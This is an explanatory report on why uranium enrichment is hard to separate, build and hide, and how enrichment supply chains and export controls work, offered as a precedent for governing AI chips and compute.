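# Why Uranium Enrichment Spreads Slowly, and What That Suggests for Controlling AI Computing Power

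## What is uranium enrichment, and why does it matter for the bomb?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the scarcer of the metal's two main forms, above its natural level of about 0.7%. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235, while a uranium bomb usually needs about 90%. The same kind of plant can make either, so governments restrict the sale of enrichment technology and international inspectors monitor many of the plants. Researchers and officials concerned about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now study those controls as a possible model for governing the specialised chips that AI depends on.

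### Uranium-235 and the chain reaction

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, which determines their chemistry, but the number of neutrons can vary. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ slightly in mass. Every uranium atom has 92 protons. An atom of uranium-235 also has 143 neutrons and an atom of uranium-238 has 146, so their masses differ by little more than 1%, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Natural uranium is 0.72% uranium-235, according to *What is Uranium?* (2023) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, so there are about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235.

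Nuclear energy comes from fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and a few new neutrons. If, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction because even a slow neutron will split it. Uranium-238 usually absorbs a slow neutron without splitting. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238, but most lose speed in collisions first, so a chain reaction in uranium-238 alone dies out.

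The proportion of the two isotopes therefore determines what uranium can be used for. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Is Enriched Uranium?* explains that natural uranium, at 0.7% uranium-235, has too little of that isotope for a bomb or for an ordinary power plant's reactor. Some reactor designs do work with natural uranium, though no bomb design does. The Canadian CANDU reactor can use it because heavy water surrounds the fuel and slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Ordinary water absorbs more, so reactors that use it need enriched fuel to make up the loss. By the World Nuclear Association's count, most of the roughly 500 commercial power reactors in operation or under construction need enriched fuel.

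### Low-enriched and highly enriched uranium

Uranium is usually classed as low-enriched if it contains less than 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched if it contains 20% or more. Narrower bands within these two classes have become standard in practice.

| Share of uranium-235 | Usual name | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7% | Natural uranium | CANDU and a few other reactor designs |
| 3–5% | Low-enriched, or reactor-grade | Most power reactors |
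| 5–20% | High-assay low-enriched | Some research reactors and planned power reactors |
| 20% and above | Highly enriched | Submarine reactors, some research reactors, weapons |
| About 90% and above | Weapon-grade (the top of the highly enriched class) | Weapons, and some research and medical work |

The 20% line is a convention, and the physics doesn't change abruptly there. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009, updated 2024) disputes the common belief that uranium enriched to less than 20% is harmless, and warns in particular about the high-assay fuel that several new reactor designs would need. Highly enriched uranium also has uses other than bombs, so holding some doesn't prove that a state is building a weapon, though there are fewer innocent explanations for it than for holding only power-station fuel.

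### One kind of plant, two purposes

Enrichment is one of the clearest examples of a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that operators of a commercial plant built to make reactor fuel could reconfigure it to produce highly enriched uranium for weapons.

Most of the effort of enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% goes into reaching 5%, because the amount of material left to process shrinks as enrichment proceeds. The percentages are therefore a misleading guide to how far reactor fuel is from weapons material. The World Nuclear Association gives this early concentration of effort as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive and supervise them closely. A country with a working fuel industry has already done much of the work that a weapons programme would require.

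A country that can enrich uranium may not want to build a bomb. Ynetnews' *Uranium enrichment* notes that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan can all enrich uranium but do not use it for weapons. Iran's intentions are disputed. It has uranium enriched to as much as 60%, far above the level used in power stations, according to IAEA figures in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Outsiders can tell from an enrichment plant what its owner could do, but they have to judge the owner's intentions from other evidence, such as the level of enrichment and the owner's openness to inspection.

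*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that a hard boundary separates civilian from military nuclear work, and that enriching to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose. There is such a boundary between owning a reactor and owning an enrichment plant. A country can run a power station on fuel bought from abroad and never enrich anything, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to prevent the spread of weapons. But the boundary doesn't hold within an enrichment plant, because civilian fuel and weapon material take different amounts of the same work. The submarine and research reactors in the IAEA's list of uses blur it further.

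Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. Reactors create it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. This report focuses on uranium because enrichment is the step that writers on AI most often compare with the use of advanced chips.

### Why material is the main hurdle

The basic idea of the bomb has been hard to keep secret from the start. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and within a few years physicists in several countries understood that an explosive chain reaction was possible in theory. Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews two historical studies of that period. One found that Szilárd had at best limited or ambiguous success, and the other described how Soviet spies got past the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American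 bomb programme.

Fissile material has been much harder to get. Mian and von Hippel (2015), in *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, write that making enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium has been the "largest obstacle" to creating nuclear weapons since the first bombs. They add that this has shaped more than fifty years of argument, on both sides, over a treaty to ban further production of such material for weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise calls the lack of usable material "the main constraining factor".

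Uranium itself is common. The IAEA estimates that it is about 500 times more common than gold in the earth's crust, and traces of it turn up in soil, water and the human body. The shortage arises because natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which ordinary chemistry cannot separate because they behave almost identically. Separating them requires exploiting their tiny difference in mass, which takes a specialised industry. A scientist can carry an idea across a border unnoticed, but Klyman and Piliero observe that large movements of reactors, fuel and enrichment machines are relatively easy to spot.

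Written knowledge does not make up for the missing industry. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite historical research showing that access to information about weapons has often not been enough for a state to acquire them. Still, the main hurdle can become less difficult. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that more groups will be able to overcome it as enrichment technology spreads.

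### Chips, training and model weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that contain a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers, called the model weights, hold what the system has learned. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without training it again.

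Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its weights to calculate a response to a new input, such as a question. A single response takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular system responds to millions of people, so the total is large. Sastry and colleagues judged in early 2024 that running models already took up most AI computation.

Compute means the computing power that both activities need. It comes mainly from AI chips, which are high-end processors that companies install in data centres. Many descend from graphics processing units, which engineers designed to draw images on screens and researchers began using for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. The chips in ordinary laptops and games consoles do not count as AI chips here. Training a leading model often takes thousands of AI chips working together in one large installation that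 uses a lot of electricity.

Sastry and colleagues describe three technical ingredients of AI: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns and operates) and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that two companies can't both have at once and that a government can count, track or stop at a border.

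### Why AI researchers looked to uranium

The nuclear precedent appeals because of that contrast. In both fields the scientific ideas spread easily, but turning them into a finished product requires a scarce physical input. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute the easiest ingredient of AI to govern: large installations are detectable, suppliers can exclude a buyer, regulators can measure quantities of computing power, and production depends on a handful of companies at several key steps. An appendix to their paper compares compute with uranium. They call the comparison imperfect but encouraging, because states have "more or less" managed the risks of enrichment for decades. Klyman and Piliero are sceptical of the nuclear analogy as a whole, but they accept that both technologies depend on "finite physical inputs".

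The idea has spread beyond academic writing. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that "We should treat AI chips more like uranium" and calls for stronger export controls and closer monitoring of where chips go. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likened a decision to let the chip designer Nvidia supply China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, answered in April that it was "madness to compare AI to those things", and also rejected a comparison between AI computing resources and enriched uranium, according to Hong in Digital Today. Both men had money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them. In September a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI rules like those for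 nuclear weapons, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it added limits on sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The purpose of such rules is disputed. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that national security is a pretext for protecting American economic power from Chinese competition. If that is right, chip controls lack something that helped nuclear controls, a danger that rival states could agree threatened them all.

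Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to learn about governing AI, and collects the standard objections to this approach. These are that AI has uses across the whole economy while a nuclear weapon has one, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the work, and that experts disagree about how serious the risks are. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it doesn't fit, because it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study the enrichment record closely, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that controls on chips will succeed because controls on enrichment did.

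## Why are uranium isotopes so hard to separate?

Uranium isotopes are hard to separate because they differ in little except mass, and their masses differ by only about 1%. Each pass through a machine separates them only slightly, so an enrichment plant has to repeat the process many times, which accounts for much of the cost. That cost has fallen a lot since the 1940s. The first American diffusion plant was larger than the Pentagon, but later methods need much less space and electricity, which makes enrichment easier to afford and harder for outsiders to notice.

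### A difference of about 1%

Refiners usually purify a metal with a chemical reaction that affects the metal and leaves the impurities alone, much as you can separate salt from sand by dissolving the salt. This works badly for isotopes because an atom's reactions depend on its electrons. The two uranium isotopes have the same number of electrons, so an acid that dissolves one dissolves the other almost equally well.

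Industry has therefore mostly relied on the isotopes' difference in mass. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* describes the two main methods. In both, operators turn the uranium into a gas, and each machine splits it into two streams, one with slightly more uranium-235 than before and the other with slightly less.

In gaseous diffusion, the gas meets a barrier full of tiny holes. Lighter molecules travel a little faster on average, so a slightly larger share of them gets through. In a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder pushes the heavier molecules outward more strongly, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in the lighter ones. Both methods only make lighter molecules more likely to end up in the richer stream, which still contains many heavy ones.

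### How weak sorting becomes a large factory

A weak separation method has to be repeated many times. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and a sorter divides them between two new bins so that one comes out slightly redder. If each pass raises the ratio of red to blue in the redder bin by 1%, then after one pass that bin has 101 red balls for every 100 blue ones, a difference too small to notice by eye.

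The gains compound like interest. At 1% a pass, the ratio reaches about 1.10 times its starting value after 10 passes, 1.42 times after 35 and 2.01 times after 70, so each doubling takes about 70 passes. A better sorter that gained 10% a pass would need only seven or eight passes to double the ratio.

Every pass also produces a bin that is slightly less red. The operator sends this poorer bin back to an earlier sorter because it still contains nearly as many red balls as the better one. Most balls go through many sorters, and some go through the same one repeatedly. If the operator threw the poorer bin away instead, and each pass split the balls evenly, a billion balls would shrink to a single ball after 30 passes.

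Such a business needs a great many sorters, nearly all of them before the first well-sorted ball comes out. They have to run for a long time, and a breakdown in one can hold up the others. The same is true of the machines in an enrichment plant. One machine is enough to show that the method works, but it produces almost nothing useful, so a state that has built one still has most of the expense ahead of it.

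### Separative work

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in the same unit for every type of machine. This standardised measure is the separative work unit, or SWU, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The number of units in an order depends on how much enriched uranium the customer wants, how far the plant has to enrich it, and how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste. Companies sell enrichment by the unit, as a service performed on the customer's uranium. By NTI's figures, American power stations use roughly 13 million units a year, and domestic plants produce about 4.8 million.

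Separative work units measure how much separation a plant does, not how much energy it uses. A diffusion plant needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant to perform the same number of units.

The coloured balls also show why most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early, while the share of uranium-235 is still low. Suppose a customer wants 100 red balls, and only one ball in a thousand in the supplier's bin is red. The first sorters have to handle at least 100,000 balls. By the time half the balls are red, only about 200 remain, assuming no red ones have been lost. Doubling the ratio takes 70 passes both early and late in the process, but the late passes involve far fewer balls.

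### Oak Ridge

The United States first solved the problem by spending heavily. The Manhattan Project built its enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the site received 60% of the project's $2 billion, according to the National Park Service. Planners had designed the town for 13,000 people, but it had 50,000 by the summer of 1944.

Officials took a gamble when they authorised the diffusion plant, K-25, in late 1942. The theory seemed sound, but the method had not yet produced even a sample of enriched uranium, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. Construction began before engineers had finished designing the process. It lasted from June 1943 to early 1945 and cost $500 million, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. The plant employed 12,000 people, and its main building measured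 half a mile by 1,000 feet. It produced minute amounts of enriched uranium through what the Department of Energy calls "myriads of repetitions".

Diffusion was one of three methods used at Oak Ridge, and all three helped produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. An electromagnetic plant, Y-12, used magnets to separate the isotopes, and a smaller plant used heat. The United States paid for all three methods because it could not wait to find out which was best. Few other countries could have afforded that in 1943, in the middle of a war.

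In August 1945, at the wartime peak, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or about 0.9% of a month's national generation. Reed gives this figure in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, based on wartime records and national statistics. The best-known figure, one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, is wrong. It comes from the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, and a sign in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes him. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of the Authority's capacity.

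Most of that electricity went to Y-12 rather than to the diffusion plant. Between November 1943 and July 1945, Y-12 used about 100 times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. According to NTI's *Nuclear 101*, the Americans abandoned electromagnetic separation after the war because it was so inefficient, and diffusion became the main method of the Cold War. Diffusion was better but still needed very large plants and a great deal of power. K-25 was the prototype for later plants at Oak Ridge and two other American sites.

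### What a plant's power use gave away

The size of a diffusion plant kept most countries from building one, and it also made such plants hard to hide. A plant's output rises in proportion to the power it consumes, so an outsider who could estimate its electricity supply could begin to estimate how much uranium it produced for bombs.

*The Decryption of a Picture*, an article by Lowenhaupt from the files of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes how an analyst used a photograph to estimate the power supply of a Soviet diffusion plant. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, noticed a picture in a Soviet magazine of the control room for the power network in the Urals, where the plant was located. Censors had taped over the names and meters on the wall display, but Reeves recognised one power station from the pattern of lines connected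 to it and worked outward from there. He checked the rest of the display against 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, balloon photographs, and the reports of returned prisoners of war. In April 1959 he estimated that the plant received about half as much power as Oak Ridge then used. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

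Power use was a good guide to whether a plant existed and roughly how big it was, but a poor guide to its efficiency. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, found that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre for producing bomb material and had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants. Its estimates of the plants' efficiency, and so of their output, remained very uncertain, because efficiency depended on details of the technology that nobody could see from outside.

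### The change to centrifuges

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a history based on declassified American documents. Diffusion cost far more but was more reliable. After the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on centrifuges, and they began to solve the problems the Americans had not. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later returned to the West and repeated some of the work at the University of Virginia.

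American officials quickly saw that centrifuges would weaken the barrier created by the size of earlier enrichment plants. In December 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's head of classification argued for keeping centrifuge designs secret because they would give an unfriendly country a way to separate isotopes with little energy (Marshall (1959), in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*). Two months later Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, reported that a centrifuge plant would need a small fraction of the power of a diffusion plant. It concluded that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult", but said that countries without much industry would need help from an industrial state and would struggle to keep the whole project hidden.

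In the same report, Union Carbide underestimated how far centrifuge development had gone. It had seen no sign that anyone had run even two centrifuges connected together, which was somewhat reassuring because uranium is hardly enriched unless connected machines repeat the separation. The Soviet Union had in fact been running a pilot plant since 1957, and by 1964 it had finished a full industrial one.

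According to Bukharin, American intelligence missed this completely. In July 1964 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing significant amounts of uranium-235 by centrifuge. The analysts based this judgment on the size of the Soviet diffusion plants, which they could measure. The centrifuges were in Novouralsk, the closed city whose power supply Reeves had carefully worked out, and the pilot plant was already running when he finished his estimate. When Zippe patented the design in the West, the Soviet authorities chose not to object, so that foreigners would keep thinking the Soviet Union depended on diffusion.

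This case is good evidence that power use stopped being a reliable guide to production, but weaker evidence that a country can hide a centrifuge plant altogether, since the Americans knew about the site and misjudged only what was inside. The Soviet Union also protected its secrets with closed cities, censored mail and a very large security service, which most states lack.

Once the size of enrichment plants became less of a barrier, Western governments tried secrecy. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would work but thought it was "worth trying". According to a January 1967 commission report cited by Burr, only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than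 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

Commercial enrichment switched to centrifuges more slowly. K-25 stopped production in 1987, and the last two American diffusion plants closed in 2001 and 2013, the latter almost half a century after the Soviet Union completed its industrial centrifuge plant. All commercial enrichment plants now operating use centrifuges.

A centrifuge plant still has to repeat the same step many times because each step separates the isotopes only slightly. Its machines also have to spin very fast for long periods without failing, which the Manhattan Project's engineers could not achieve. But a government no longer needs a building larger than the Pentagon or a power supply that foreign analysts can trace. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s.

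### The concern over lasers

Laser enrichment could weaken the barrier again. It uses light tuned to affect only one isotope, so it can separate the isotopes more fully in a single pass than methods that depend on mass. NTI warns that laser plants may be smaller than centrifuge plants and use less electricity, which would make them harder to detect from satellite images or power use. Many of the components also have ordinary uses in medicine and manufacturing, which makes suspicious purchases harder to recognise. NTI adds that a secret laser programme would still be difficult, because it would need rare expertise and powerful lasers that many states would struggle to obtain.

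On 30 November 2026, the NRC licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build and operate a laser enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, after a 16-month review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The plant would recover usable uranium from the leftovers of earlier enrichment. The company aims to start production in 2030 but has not yet made a final decision to invest in the $1.76 billion project (Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*).

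A licence does not guarantee that a plant will be built. The NRC licensed a commercial laser plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, in 2012, but by December 2020 nobody had begun to build it, and the company gave up the licence the following month. Predictions that laser enrichment will save space, power and money come largely from its developers, who have completed a large demonstration but have never run a commercial plant. If the Paducah plant achieves those savings, NTI argues, international inspectors will have to adapt, because they developed their current methods for centrifuge plants.

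## Where can the nuclear supply chain be controlled?

Governments have the tightest control over enrichment, where four companies own more than 99% of the world's capacity and a new plant takes years to build. They have much less control over mining, because many countries have uranium in the ground. A state that builds its own enrichment plant no longer depends on the four companies, so exporting countries also restrict sales of enrichment machinery.

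### From the mine to the reactor

Uranium passes through mining, milling, conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication before it reaches a reactor. This can take 18 months, according to *Uranium market*, a page from Yellow Cake, a company that buys and stores uranium as an investment.

Kazakhstan mines 43% of the world's uranium, and four countries mine more than three-quarters, according to the International Energy Agency's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025). Buyers still have a choice, since American power companies bought uranium from at least 11 sellers in 2025. About three-quarters of that uranium came from Canada, Kazakhstan and Australia, according to the *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which also gives the number of sellers. A mill, usually near the mine, crushes the ore and extracts the uranium as a powder called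 yellowcake.

Governments can see much of the uranium trade and can refuse to take part in it. Australia sells uranium only to countries that have signed an agreement with it on peaceful use. In the European Union, the Euratom Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear materials, as Hübel (2025), its director general, explains. But a country with its own deposits doesn't need a seller's permission. A weapons programme also needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so a deposit too poor to interest a mining company may be enough.

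A conversion plant purifies the yellowcake and turns it into a compound that enrichment plants can use as a gas. Five companies do nearly all the commercial work: Cameco in Canada, ConverDyn in the United States, Orano in France, Rosatom in Russia and the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). Rosatom was the EU's largest supplier in 2024, with 22% of the market, according to vaee's *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*.

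Conversion has almost as few suppliers as enrichment, but it is a weaker point of control because a state with a chemical industry can learn to do the work itself.

Enrichment is much harder to learn, even for rich countries with no embargo against them. Japan planned to have 1.5 million separative work units of annual capacity by 2022. According to the World Nuclear Association, Japan has installed newer machines with a capacity of about 75,000 units since 2012 and hopes to add another 375,000 units by 2027. Centrus, an American company, spent years on a large plant in Ohio, ran short of money and shut down its demonstration machines in 2016. Brazil has enriched uranium since 2009 and aims to meet the needs of its few reactors by 2037.

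Officials can also see more at an enrichment plant than at a mine. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, weighs and checks each cylinder of its product to meet the accounting rules of European, American and international regulators, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025*. Governments can also refuse a customer directly, because they own all or most of each of the four big enrichment companies.

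The next stage is fuel fabrication, in which a plant presses enriched uranium into pellets, seals them in metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies that fit one design of reactor. A power station can't change supplier until another company has designed a matching assembly and regulators have approved it. EU operators of Russian-designed reactors depended on Russia for this reason, but all of them had contracts with other suppliers by the end of 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. Controlling fabrication gives a supplier power over a customer's electricity, but it does little to prevent a bomb because fabrication doesn't raise the share of uranium-235.

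Few countries export reactors. Of the 52 reactors on which construction began between 2017 and the end of 2024, 25 were of Chinese design and 23 of Russian design, according to the International Energy Agency's *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power*. Reactors are large and easy to see, and suppliers can attach conditions to a sale, such as the return of spent fuel. These conditions matter mainly for controlling plutonium rather than enrichment.

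### The enrichment market in 2026

Rosatom is by far the largest of the four companies. The capacities below come from the World Nuclear Association, Urenco's annual report and Euromaidan Press' *Next five years* (2026). The Chinese figure is an estimate. The shares are calculated as if the four companies made up the whole market.

| Company | Owners | Annual capacity (million separative work units) | Share |
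|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russian state | 27.1 | 44% |
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, two German utilities | 17.2 | 28% |
| CNNC | Chinese state | About 10 | 16% |
| Orano | Mainly the French state | 7.5 | 12% |

CNNC mostly supplies China's own reactors, so foreign buyers have in practice chosen among the other three. That may change, because CNNC is looking for export customers and the World Nuclear Association expects Chinese capacity to reach 17 million units by 2030, about equal to Urenco's today.

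The market had too much capacity for most of the past decade, and prices were low. The price of a separative work unit for immediate delivery was $60 in March 2016 and $92 in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. By the end of 2025 it was about $200. Most American power companies buy on older long-term contracts and paid an average of $108.70 that year.

High prices have not produced new plants quickly. Orano decided in October 2023 to expand its French plant by a third and expects production to start in 2028, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). It has also applied to build a plant at Oak Ridge nearly as large as its existing French one. In June 2026 Urenco announced a second plant in New Mexico, which should start production in 2032 and reach full capacity in 2036, according to Power Magazine. Both companies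 already have the technology, trained staff and customers. A state without them would probably wait longer for a plant of commercial size.

Market share, however, is a poor measure of weapons risk. India, Pakistan and Iran have small centrifuge plants that sell to nobody and together make up less than 1% of world capacity. A plant too small to keep a power station running can still be large enough for a weapons programme. The four companies can therefore put pressure on a country that wants to buy fuel, but not on one that has its own centrifuges.

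### Leverage over friendly customers

A supplier at a chokepoint has power over all its customers, including those with no interest in weapons, such as American power companies. In 2025 these companies bought 26% of their enrichment from Russia and 23% from the domestic plant, with most of the rest coming from France, Britain and the Netherlands. The Russian share had been 17% a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). Sobalvarro (2025) examined American trade data for each stage of the fuel cycle and found heavy dependence on Russia for enriched uranium, but apparently little for mining, milling or conversion.

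Congress responded to the invasion of Ukraine with the *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act* (2024). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the ban took effect in August 2024 and lasts until the end of 2040. According to the US Department of Energy's *Russian Uranium Ban Waiver Guidance*, the Secretary of Energy can waive the ban if a reactor or an American nuclear company has no other viable source of fuel to keep operating, or if the import serves the national interest. Centrus, which resells Russian enriched uranium, obtained a waiver for deliveries in 2024 and 2025, but the department put off its decision on 2026 and 2027, S&P Global (2024) reported.

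The ban has done little so far to reduce American purchases. Russia's share was 20% in 2024, according to Exchange Monitor, so it rose in the first full year after the law took effect. In November 2026 Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, told reporters that the terms of its deliveries to the United States had not changed and that the business was still substantial, according to Interfax's *Лихачев сообщил о сохранении прежних параметров поставок урана в США* (2026). Likhachev has a reason to make the ban look weak, but the American purchase figures for 2025 support his account. The ban will not be fully tested until 1 January 2028, when the power to grant waivers ends. The new plants in New Mexico and Oak Ridge will not be ready by then.

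The EU has not banned Russian enriched uranium. According to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026), EU purchases from Russia rose from 2.45 million units in 2024 to 2.74 million in 2025, although Russia's share fell slightly, to 22.6%, because European plants delivered much more. *Power Plays*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Russia can keep its Western customers by exploiting differences between countries' restrictions. It recommends that governments act together while building replacement capacity.

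Allies can also limit each other. Urenco owns the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, which the American government regulates but doesn't manage. The treaty that allowed Urenco to build there restricts the company's technology to peaceful purposes, so the US government needs American technology to enrich uranium for its navy and weapons programme.

In the early 1970s the United States controlled the supply of enriched uranium to non-communist countries, selling them nearly all they bought. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, and it made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. The next year Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany that included enrichment technology. European governments were already building their own plants, and the American decision strengthened the case for doing so. A supplier that refuses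 a customer, or only seems unreliable, can weaken its control by giving buyers a reason to find another supplier or make the product themselves.

### Fuel enriched to just under 20%

Western countries have even less capacity to make the high-assay fuel that several new reactor designs need. Russia is still the only commercial supplier of some types of advanced fuel, according to *European nuclear regulators warn of escalating accident risks in Ukraine this winter* (2026), by the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. Developers of new reactors have trouble finding customers when they lack a reliable source of fuel, and enrichment companies don't want to build plants for reactors that may never exist.

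To try to solve this, the American government has awarded contracts of about $900 million each to Orano, a start-up called General Matter and a subsidiary of Centrus, for ordinary and high-assay reactor fuel. Centrus delivered its first small batch of high-assay fuel from Ohio in November 2023, but missed its 2024 target because the Department of Energy delivered storage cylinders late. It signed its new contract in July 2026 and intends to start operating its Ohio machines commercially, according to Centrus Energy's *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026). Deliveries to one customer, the reactor developer Antares, should begin by the end of the decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026).

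Urenco expects to offer fuel of this kind from its English plant in 2031 and already has buyers. One is the Swedish reactor developer Blykalla, which signed in November 2026. World Nuclear News' *Urenco, Blykalla sign HALEU deal* (2026) calls this the first such contract for a commercial lead-cooled reactor. In the same month, Urenco's New Mexico plant filled its first cylinder of uranium enriched to an intermediate level, up to 10%. This was the first commercial production of such fuel in the Western world, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026).

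These projects reduce dependence on Russia but also add plants that make material closer to weapon-grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists' warning about high-assay fuel applies to Western plants as well as Russian ones, although the United States and Britain already have nuclear weapons. Exporting reactors that need the fuel is the greater risk, because the buyers would hold stocks of it or might want to make their own.

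### Controlling the equipment

A state that wants its own enrichment plant has to make the machinery or buy it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members export specialised nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can check the material it processes. The treaty doesn't list the equipment, so a group of exporting countries began meeting in 1971 to agree on a list. Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, led the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. Its list is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for inspection.

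In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France even though it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group published its own guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 member governments. It asks members to be especially careful about exporting enrichment technology.

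The early lists covered only items designed or prepared specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment machinery. These are fairly easy to control, since few companies make them and an order for one reveals a good deal about the buyer's plans. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built much of a secret weapons programme with ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list for dual-use items, such as industrial machinery, materials and measuring instruments. Most buyers of these goods do no nuclear work, so a total ban would do great harm to ordinary industry.

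Governments use licences to separate the few worrying orders from the many harmless ones. The exporter applies to its own government and names the buyer and the intended use. Officials compare this with what they know from intelligence and earlier applications, and may ask the buyer's government for a promise of peaceful use. If officials refuse the licence, they notify the other members, who are supposed to consult them before approving the same sale. Many governments can also block exports of unlisted items that they suspect will go to a weapons programme.

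Controlling the dual-use goods on the group's list is much harder than watching four enrichment companies. Sastry and colleagues cite Doyle (2019), who found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each good. If a good has 59, one careless manufacturer can undo the caution of the rest. Even with 6, control depends on every government that licenses them. The range doesn't show how many manufacturers are in countries outside the group, which may matter more than the total. Sastry and colleagues use the count to argue that computing power may be easier to control, because some steps in making chips are done by only one company.

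The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no power to enforce its guidelines, which aren't legally binding. Each member writes them into its own law, interprets them and decides how much to spend on checking compliance. The group decides by consensus, so one member can block a change that all the others want. The guidelines require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. Pakistan doesn't accept this, but China has sold it reactors, arguing that an agreement from before China joined the group in 2004 covered the sales. Other members objected but could not stop the sales.

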